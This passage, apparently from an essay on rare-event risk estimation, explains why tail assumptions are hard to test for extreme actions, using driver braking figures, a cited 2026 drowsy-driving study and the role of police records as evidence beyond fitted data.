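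The main objection to tail assumptions is that they are hardest to test for the rarest actions, where they matter most. Suppose a record shows that drivers brake harder than 4 m/s² in one of every 1,000 moments and harder than 5 m/s² in one of every 10,000. An exponential tail and a power law can both fit these figures. But for braking harder than 9 m/s², the exponential gives a probability of one in 100 million, while the power law gives about 23 in 100 million. A record of a million moments would probably contain no braking that hard under either assumption, and a tester with enough data to choose between them would have little need to assume either.

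Extreme actions may also have different causes from ordinary ones. *A Portfolio-Anchored Frequency-Severity Risk Index for Trip and Driver Assessment* (2026) compares three motorway trips by the same driver, who was drowsy on one. The drowsy trip's overall pattern of acceleration looked normal, but it had more of the most extreme braking. A tail fitted to alert driving could match every alert trip and still underestimate how often this driver brakes that hard.

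Police records reduce the problem for driving because they provide evidence from beyond the range of the fitted data. Few other activities have comparable records. An online shop could compare how often its simulated customers sue with how many lawsuits it actually receives, but no outside agency counts blank messages.
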